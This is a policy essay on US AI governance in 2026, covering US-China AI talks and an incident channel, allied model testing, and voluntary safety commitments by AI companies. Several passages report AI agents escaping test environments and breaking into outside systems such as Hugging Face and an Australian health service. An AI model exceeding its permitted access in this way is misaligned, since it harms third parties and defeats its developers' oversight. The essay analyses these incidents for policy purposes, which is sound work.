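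The administration is more willing to make rules for other countries on its own. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule for data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard reports that the rule uses US export licences to keep Chinese companies from getting advanced computing power there. In its Action Plan, the administration asks allies to copy US export controls and suggests tariffs on those that undercut them. The administration therefore objects more to sharing authority with other governments than to rules that cross borders.

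Unilateral rules are quick and no rival can veto them, but they make partners uneasy. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees a tension between seeking "dominance" in public and persuading allies to build on American technology, since some already worry about depending on American cloud companies. Kratsios's answer in New Delhi was "sovereign" AI, in which a country buys American infrastructure, owns it, and adapts the models to its own language and laws. He may well be right that this would give poorer countries more than a UN committee could. But under the November rule, a country that owns American chips is still subject to American licences.

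### Security through staying ahead

According to the Action Plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan also treats the American lead as a source of warning, because American models are the most advanced and their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. If CAISI finds that a new model can break into power stations, for example, the government has time to prepare before a hostile state builds something similar. A country that slowed down would lose this warning and would still face the danger if its rivals kept going.

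How useful the warning is depends on how long the lead is. According to Epoch AI's figures from 2026, open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. That may be long enough to repair much vulnerable software, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. The administration can fairly respond that a short lead should be extended, and that tighter export controls do this.

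A lead protects a country from other countries' AI, though, and not from its own. The administration disagrees most with supporters of a treaty about this second danger. The supporters fear that developers will lose control of a very capable system, which would be just as dangerous if the system were American. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the administration's stance to its scepticism about risks of that size. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely will care more about winning the race.

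After the Security Council debate, Axios (2025) raised a further risk of staying out of international agreements. If an AI disaster happened, the United States might not belong to any global arrangement for dealing with it. Washington could still negotiate directly with the affected governments, but it would have to work out procedures during the emergency.

### Why two critics expect treaties to backfire

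The most detailed case from outside government is *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), which appeared in *Lawfare*, a national security publication, nine days after Trump returned to office. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, think dialogue between countries is wise but binding limits on American AI would be foolish. Two weeks later, R Street praised Vance's speech for its vision of "permissionless innovation", in which developers can build things without asking first.

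They predict that an agreement would have several unintended effects. Other countries would use American restraint to catch up or even move ahead. Authoritarian governments would work together in the negotiations to weaken international norms, as Russia and China have done with rules for the internet. Limits on what AI can do might also restrict speech and access to knowledge, and foreign governments could press the United States to give up some of the First Amendment's protection against such restrictions.

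McBride and Thierer's argument depends heavily on the difficulty of verifying compliance. Nuclear agreements had a clear goal, and inspectors could look for materials that were rare, expensive or hard to move. McBride and Thierer see no equally clear goal for AI, because people disagree about what "safe" or "fair" means even within one country. Training a leading model still takes enormous resources, but they expect this to change quickly. They argue that inspectors would then need detailed access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant. They conclude that nations cheat on agreements when their security is at stake.

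These objections are strongest against an agreement on how models should behave. To decide whether a Chinese model was "aligned", an inspector would need to examine the model itself, and Beijing might reject the conclusion. A limit on the computation used in training would be easier to check, since inspectors can begin by counting chips. It also wouldn't regulate a model's opinions, so it threatens free speech less directly. The critics' worry about access still partly applies, because the MIRI draft would require developers of medium-sized models to give inspectors code and data.

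Their forecast about cost is partly right. Reaching a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, but developing the most advanced models is still very expensive, as the spending figures Kratsios quoted show. Only a few companies can afford to do it, and governments can identify them.

The claim that AI agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining it. Two decades later, it signed START and accepted limits that American inspectors could check by visiting its missile bases. That record supports the critics' case against AI agreements that rely on trust, but it also supports the case for agreements with inspections, if inspecting data centres turns out to be practical.

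McBride and Thierer also played down the danger, citing research that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The White House disagreed six months later, saying in its Action Plan that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in these areas and in cyberattacks.

### Oversight at home

In place of global rules, the administration offers testing, security measures and some domestic regulation. The Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The plan was stricter about biology, where it would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The White House wanted to enforce this requirement instead of "relying on voluntary attestation". The administration therefore accepts some compulsory safety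 rules, but it has been much more reluctant to apply them to the companies that build the models.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 places its firm duties on the government, which must decide which models the order covers. Developers can decline to give officials early access. A second order, signed on 29 September, requires even less of developers. It directs federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump signed it on the same day as the voluntary accord with six companies.

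Kratsios has also promised a national policy framework, which Congress would have to pass. In New Delhi he listed its aims as protecting children, preventing censorship, respecting intellectual property and safeguarding workers, families and communities. His list did not include loss of control over AI or AI-assisted weapons.

This approach faced a hard test in mid-2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems while the company was still evaluating them. The early access in the June order can come too late to prevent damage during testing. Self-policing also depends on executives acting on internal safety warnings, but Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

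The administration replied that the companies were correcting the problem themselves. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. The accord the companies signed provides for outside evaluators and mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so stricter rules could follow. The government has also shown that it will impose restrictions when it sees a security threat. In June it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

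The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence for a mandatory American law than for a treaty. Both companies were American, so Congress could have required safer testing without any other country's agreement. The administration is right that domestic measures could be enough in this case, but the ones it has chosen are mostly voluntary. Congress could not address a similar failure at a Chinese company in the same way, because American law does not govern how that company tests its models. Export controls could limit the chips available for that testing, but the United States would need China's cooperation to change the company's safety practices.

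## The case for limited agreements with China and with allies

A limited agreement involves few governments and deals with a problem that all of them want to solve. Its supporters expect it to succeed where a global treaty would not, because two governments can settle a text faster than 190 and neither has to give up its position in the AI race. A president can also make a purely political commitment at a summit without asking Congress, though a successor can drop it just as easily. Treasury Secretary Bessent defended talks with China along these lines on 10 November 2026, saying the two countries had to show that nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

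The problem an agreement addresses matters more than how many countries join it. Limits on training, unlike agreements on handling accidents, put each country in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If an American AI system breaks into a Chinese network by mistake and Beijing takes it for an attack, both countries may suffer from what follows, so both gain from a quick explanation even while they race.

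The Cold War offers some support for limited agreements, which can make a race less likely to end in a war that nobody wanted but do not slow it down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of certain accidents with nuclear weapons. Neither step removed any missiles, and the arms race went on for years.

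### From Geneva to Beijing

The US and China had different purposes in their first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as one pillar of a stable relationship, much as it had treated talks on climate. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The delegations reflected this difference. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, rather than its arms control department.

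Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026. It was also easy to reach, since neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine and neither gave the other a way to verify compliance.

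The talks resumed only after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US government had still not published a matching statement when the Asia Society wrote its briefing that summer.

### The September agreement in two versions

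American and Chinese officials held their first AI session under the new arrangement in September, as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials met in New York before the summit and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

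Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents but published separate accounts. The table draws on the texts reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The agenda comes from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

| | United States | China |
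|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Expected agenda | Bessent: checks on models before release, human authority over major decisions | No work areas in the public summary |

The two accounts agree on the main points. The White House said that both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", but Beijing kept writing "AI", which suggests that the Chinese side did not consider the name part of the deal. The difference in the last row matters more, because only the American side had publicly raised testing models before release, so Beijing had not committed itself to discussing it.

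ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, in its readout, China also promised a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between the two militaries. An AI system could set off a military crisis, so the two governments may eventually have to coordinate the AI safety channel with the military one.

Kratsios quickly set a limit, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An exchange of warnings is consistent with the administration's wider opposition to global rules because it gives no outside body any power over American companies.

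Trump's own position was less clear. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi was more cautious about the technology and said it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by 2 October Trump had turned down proposals for joint safety work.

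Trump did not necessarily contradict himself by refusing joint safety rules while wanting a hotline, but his refusal left American negotiators with little to offer beyond the hotline.

### What Shenzhen added

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, during the Pacific Rim summit in Shenzhen. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The report does not list any guardrails, and Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is therefore weak evidence of an agreement on safety measures.

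The understanding on military AI is more specific, but the public wording comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. Lawder and Chiacu quote him giving it three different scopes:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

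The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The third would allow that drone to act alone once a human had approved the operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each decision or one who approves hundreds an hour. The Lima statement had none of these problems because it concerned one decision that very few people can make.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, but the rest of the relationship is less secure. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the summit. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, so a serious dispute over chips could stop both. The dialogue also depends on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi, "As long as you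 and I are in charge ..."

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. EconoTimes reported that, two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and neither appears to have announced a separate meeting of experts by early December. Bessent had said in advance that the summit would move the dialogue forward, so the two sides may count the presidents' meeting as the promised exchange. That meeting lasted about an hour and also covered farm trade, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, so the two sides could not have used it to compare methods for testing advanced models, as Bessent had described. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

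### Officials who know and officials who decide

A shortage of qualified officials may also have slowed the talks. The Asia Society finds that both Washington and Beijing have an "expertise-authority gap" between the officials who can test frontier models and those who can make decisions about them.

CAISI lacks political backing as well as legal power. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the June executive order. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff. The NSA has technical skill and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for opening talks with China.

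China has a similar problem, in that an American official who wanted to compare test results would have no obvious person to contact there. The Cyberspace Administration of China clears generative AI services for public use, but its main work is controlling online information and data. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks but cannot give orders to the security services, the army or the economic planners. The nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutes. It does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

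It is hard to establish whether this gap ended the Geneva talks, as the Asia Society believes, because a new administration may simply have dropped its predecessor's project. The gap is more convincing as a guide to which agreements are feasible. Two presidents can issue a statement about nuclear weapons with almost no technical help. An exchange on testing needs specialists who are allowed to share what they know, and an incident channel has to bring specialists and decision-makers together within hours.

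Trump's Super Intelligence Force could narrow the gap on the American side, but it does nothing about the Chinese side.

The Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a set of small arrangements, such as channels between testing bodies and a few confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms control treaty. It would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse, where both governments already see a danger, and address loss of control over AI later, if at all. Cyberattacks are the harder place to start because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing American technology. Cooperation on nuclear and biological weapons looks more promising because China's official AI safety framework lists their misuse as a risk and neither country wants to help others acquire them.

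Even there, the two sides could disagree over access to models. Chinese researchers argue that properly assessing a model's safety requires access to it. In Washington, that can sound like a request for American technology. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

### When an AI agent enters the other country's systems

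OpenAI has disclosed an incident similar to those the channel might handle. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack.

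Suppose instead that an AI agent being tested at an American company enters the network of a Chinese regional health authority, copies files and leaves behind software that would let it return. The network's Chinese operator would see an intrusion from computers in the United States, which might look much the same as American spying. To keep the two governments from misreading the event, the channel would need at least the following.

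| Stage | Contacts | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The company's security team and a US official on duty at all hours | Logs of what the agent did, when, and from which addresses | Is this serious enough to report to China? |
| Warning | The US official and a Chinese counterpart, with interpreters | The systems affected, the times and the addresses | Will China wait before it responds? |
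| Containment | Engineers at the company and at the health authority | Proof that the agent has stopped, and a list of what it left behind | Who can order the company to shut it down? |
| Follow-up | Testing experts from both governments | The cause, and whether other copies of the model might do the same | Must the company change its tests? |

The public documents settle almost none of this. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found that by mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical accident could still look like an attack. The 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union was clearer. It described the kind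 of nuclear accident that required notice, and it obliged the country that owned the weapon to try to make it harmless.

If the reporting threshold is limited to threats to national security, as the Americans first proposed, the health authority's case might go unreported until Beijing had drawn its own conclusions. Reporting every intrusion, however, will give officials so many alerts that they may overlook an important one.

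The delay before OpenAI recognised its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that discovery could be the slowest stage. In the Chinese case, Beijing might know about the attack days before Washington did. A channel that carried only warnings from the country responsible would go unused during that time, so the victim also needs to be able to ask questions through it, and the US government needs a quick way to pass them to every American developer.

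The United States would also need to convince China that a break-in by an AI agent was an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially put the chance of an accident at 40% and the chance of a deliberate attack at 60%. A bare denial should not change their estimate, because the United States would also deny a deliberate attack. Detailed logs are better evidence, since an honest government could usually provide them, while a dishonest one would often have to withhold or invent them. If Washington would send logs that match China's own records in 90% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, receiving such logs should raise the estimated chance of an accident to 75%. The two governments should therefore agree in advance on what evidence to send, although the logs might reveal how the agent broke in and how capable the model is.

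The reverse case is more complicated, because if a Chinese model breaks into an American system, the culprit may be someone running an open-weight model outside China rather than the Chinese government or a Chinese company. Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. It is unclear whether Beijing would have to report an attack that a criminal in a third country carried out using a Chinese model, or whether it would know about the attack.

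A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Refusals like this are a reason to have the engineers and duty officers rehearse together before an emergency, and to let them reply without waiting for their leaders.

### Testing models with allies

The United States already cooperates in a limited way with friendly governments through the international network of testing institutes, which does not include China. The network shows that governments can work together without taking up the question of rules.

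In a joint test, several institutes examine the same models and compare their methods. American, British and Singaporean specialists led the first one in November 2024, using a model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts missing from a text. A 2025 exercise examined AI agents, including the risks that they leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes were more interested in the method than in the scores. Small choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets or how a tester translates a question, can change the result.

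This work is slow, but a binding agreement would need it. If two governments test the same model and one finds it dangerous while the other finds it safe, they cannot enforce a common limit. The network also avoids much of the distrust that hampers the talks with China, because its members already share other sensitive information.

The network's weakness is that a bad test result has no consequences. The institutes have no common threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release, and CAISI could not enforce one. The network has lasted through a change of administration, unlike the Geneva talks, perhaps because it requires so little of its members. As a modest next step, allies could accept each other's test results, which would spare companies repeated testing and give them a reason to cooperate.

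### Pax Silica

The administration has put more effort into a different kind of agreement with allies. Pax Silica, an initiative led by Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, aims to secure the supply chain for American AI data centres. In November 2026 the United States and several partners agreed on a declaration to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. Reports differ on the number of partners. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which summarises a *Financial Times* article, counts nine governments including the United States.

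The word "safeguard" in that headline is misleading for anyone interested in AI safety. The declaration concerns the security of supplies, such as whether China could cut off a material or obtain a protected technology. It does not cover what a model can do or how a company tests it, so a country could keep every promise in the declaration and still host a developer that released a dangerous model.

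Pax Silica is nevertheless good evidence for part of the case for limited agreements. An administration that rejects global governance of AI was willing to plan jointly with a small group of governments when it saw a direct benefit. The same group could in principle attach safety conditions to the supply of chips, for example by selling only to data centres whose operators report serious incidents. Such conditions would give a limited agreement some of the force that the testing network lacks, but they would also make Beijing more suspicious of American safety proposals, since China already objects to the chip controls.

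## The case for voluntary commitments by companies, and what they have promised

A voluntary commitment needs only the company's consent, whereas an agreement with China or with allies needs another government's. Because most frontier developers are American, commitments from a few US companies can cover much of the industry. Some supporters see these commitments as a stopgap until governments pass laws or sign treaties, while others think they can replace both.

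The Biden administration treated voluntary commitments as a stopgap. The Trump administration leans towards treating them as a substitute for regulation. On the day of the September 2026 accord, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Other governments have at least accepted the voluntary approach, since the Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reports.

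### Why ask companies when a treaty is out of reach

Company promises need no vote in Congress, so companies can make them quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the September accord came from a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft. Within a week of the dinner, six companies and the president had signed. By contrast, the START treaty took nine years to negotiate and then needed the Senate's consent.

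The comparison with START makes the accord look more impressive than it is, because START required two rivals to give up weapons, and promises that require less can be made faster. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to.

Companies also know the technology better than legislators do and often learn of new dangers first. In the accord, the signatories promise to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), that clause followed disclosures by three of them. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Neither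 of the two earlier sets of promises mentions this danger.

But companies that write their own rules also choose what to leave out. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for help controlling the pace of automated AI research. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but contains no promise about that pace.

A company can revise a promise as soon as the science changes, whereas amending a treaty usually means asking every party to consent again. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would publish their reasons for any change. But a company can just as easily loosen a promise when a competitor pulls ahead.

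A promise can also apply wherever the company works. A national law may not cover a model that a company trains abroad, but a promise to test every frontier model does, and customers in Brazil and Germany benefit from the same tests. However, if the company publishes a model's weights, the learned parameters that make it work, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and is not bound by the promise.

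### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. All seven companies are American. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists what they agreed to do:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse
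- share information about managing risks with other companies, governments, civil society and academics
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them
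- give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but they cannot tell whether it has given "priority" to research on bias, because the companies did not specify a budget or number of staff. The companies would probably have kept the last promise anyway, since they can sell useful medical software.

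The promise to test has a larger gap, because the companies did not say what result would stop a release. A company could find that its model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, release the model anyway, and still claim to have tested it as promised. The companies agreed to start immediately, but the White House set no date for any particular step, appointed nobody to check progress and named no penalty.

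The commitments also had a diplomatic purpose. The administration wanted them to support Japan's work on AI in the G7 and the summit that Britain was about to host. It had consulted 20 governments about them, including those of Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, but not China's. American companies could therefore provide a model for an international standard before any government had agreed to one.

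### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

That standard spread ten months later. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names 16 organisations that accepted a common set of promises:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Other countries:** Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China)

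More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official web page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The signatories affirmed a list of existing good practices that matches all eight White House promises. Companies in Seoul, Paris and Beijing took on commitments first made in Washington, and no legislature had to vote. This is good evidence that company promises can spread to other countries, at least on paper.

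The main addition was a promise by each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds at which the company would consider severe risks intolerable without further safeguards.

Suppose a company decides that a model would be intolerable if it could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would go through roughly these steps:

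1. It tests the model before release and, where appropriate, during training, to see how close it is to the threshold.
2. If the model is too close, the company adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests and protecting its weights from theft.
3. It judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.
4. If the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may continue. If no safeguard can bring the risk down far enough, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

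The fourth step is the strongest promise in any of the three sets, because it requires a company to give up a product. Its weakness is that the company itself chooses the threshold, designs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The government of the country where the company has its headquarters contributes to the thresholds only "as appropriate". Two companies could therefore keep the same promise and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

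The promise of openness has exceptions too. A company may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share more with its home government, as appropriate. These exceptions are reasonable, since publishing the details of a dangerous test could help someone misuse the model. But they also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had a good reason to withhold something.

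The companies said that their risk thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the United States joined an agreement that defined an intolerable level of risk, the American companies that made the commitments would already have said that their thresholds should match it. The clause has little effect while the United States stays out of such agreements.

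### The accord of September 2026

The third set, officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is one page long, with a second page of signatures. Six executives signed it with President Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. All their companies except Nvidia were original Seoul signatories.

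Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company commits to what the accord calls four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls:** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, during both training and deployment.
2. **An internal team:** The team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
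3. **An outside auditor or evaluator:** An independent body assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

In 2023 the companies promised to let outsiders test their models. The accord lets outsiders examine a company's procedures, which may reveal more than testing the models. A test before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, but an auditor might have noticed earlier that the test environment was not secure.

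However, an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" may not check whether they are strict enough, so a company with weak controls that worked as designed could pass. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord sets no thresholds and includes no promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous. The companies promise to fix problems, but not to stop training or delay a release while they do so.

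The accord set no penalties and no timeline, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that breaks it would face only criticism, and perhaps the president's anger, with no fine under the accord itself. On the day of the signing, he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee the companies. He later unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, which the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help to lead, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord's four layers do not include reporting incidents to the government, so officials were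 already asking for more than the companies had agreed to.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord. Both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments. Their absence from the accord matters because they develop their own models and rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic.

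Outside experts disagreed about the accord's value. Rugaber and colleagues quote Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, replied that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger. Narayanan's point is a good reason to let companies choose their own methods, but a weaker one for making compliance voluntary.

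### The deadlines set in December

The companies agreed to dates on 3 December, when their representatives met members of the task force. Stan lists five steps:

| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
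| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But most of the deadlines are for starting work, and none requires an auditor to finish an assessment. The standards are "internal", so one company's minimum could be much lower than another's. The last step, a board meeting, is an even weaker commitment, because the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

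The table compares the three sets of promises.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Biden administration | British and South Korean governments | Zuckerberg proposed it; Trump backed and signed it |
| Who signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at first; later others, including Nvidia | 16 organisations at first, nine of them American; later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
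| Main promises | Test models before release, protect weights, report on capabilities | Publish a safety framework; withhold a model if its risks stay above the threshold | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| By when | Immediately, with no dates for particular steps | Framework by the February 2025 summit in France | No dates at first; now 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
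| Who checks | Independent experts do some of the testing; nobody checks overall compliance | Each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its own board |
| What follows a breach | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the first signatories of all three, and Nvidia joined the earlier two after their launch. The promises have become more specific about how a company should organise its safety work, but the accord, the newest set, does not repeat the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. All six companies that signed the accord are still publicly committed to that promise, because the accord does not cancel it.

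### What companies cannot promise

Even if every company kept its word, voluntary commitments could not replace every part of a treaty, most obviously the duties it would place on governments. Google cannot promise that American officials will answer a warning from Beijing, open a military data centre to inspectors or refrain from building a dangerous system in secret. Some of the worst risks may come from states, which company promises do not bind.

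Company promises are also hard to use in a bargain with another country. In a treaty, the United States might accept limits because China accepted the same ones, but the September accord places no duty on any Chinese developer. A president also cannot easily offer the accord to Xi as a concession, because Washington cannot guarantee that OpenAI or Meta will still follow it next year. The Seoul commitments do include a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, but DeepSeek was not among the original 16 signatories. Neither Chinese nor American signatories would face a penalty for breaking those commitments.

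Inspection is another difference. Under the accord, the company chooses its auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Neither the public nor a foreign government has a right to see the results. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but there the law sets standards for the audit and punishes fraud. In the earlier example of two racing countries, a private audit does little to reassure a rival, because the rival never learns what the auditor found. Companies could help by publishing the results, which they could do without a treaty, but letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre would need the government's agreement.

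The more burdensome a voluntary commitment is, the more reason companies have not to sign it. If the promised checks delayed each new model by two months, a competitor that declined to sign and skipped them would gain those two months, which is half of the four-month lead that the best closed models had over open ones in mid-2026.

A treaty can bind developers in the countries that join it, whether or not those developers agree to its limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would treat unauthorised AI development that broke its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose. Governments would have to apply this rule through their own laws, and it would not cover countries outside the treaty.

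Competition law may also prevent companies from making the promise that would matter most, which is to slow the improvement of their products together. Rivals that agreed to do this could face an antitrust case, even if their purpose was safety. This is one reason Amodei wants government support for coordination among frontier companies. All three sets of promises avoid the problem because under them each company manages its own models, with no joint limit on how fast the companies advance.

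### From promise to law

People who see company promises as a stopgap argue that the promises let companies try out a rule before governments make it compulsory, so a later law can draw on practices that already work.

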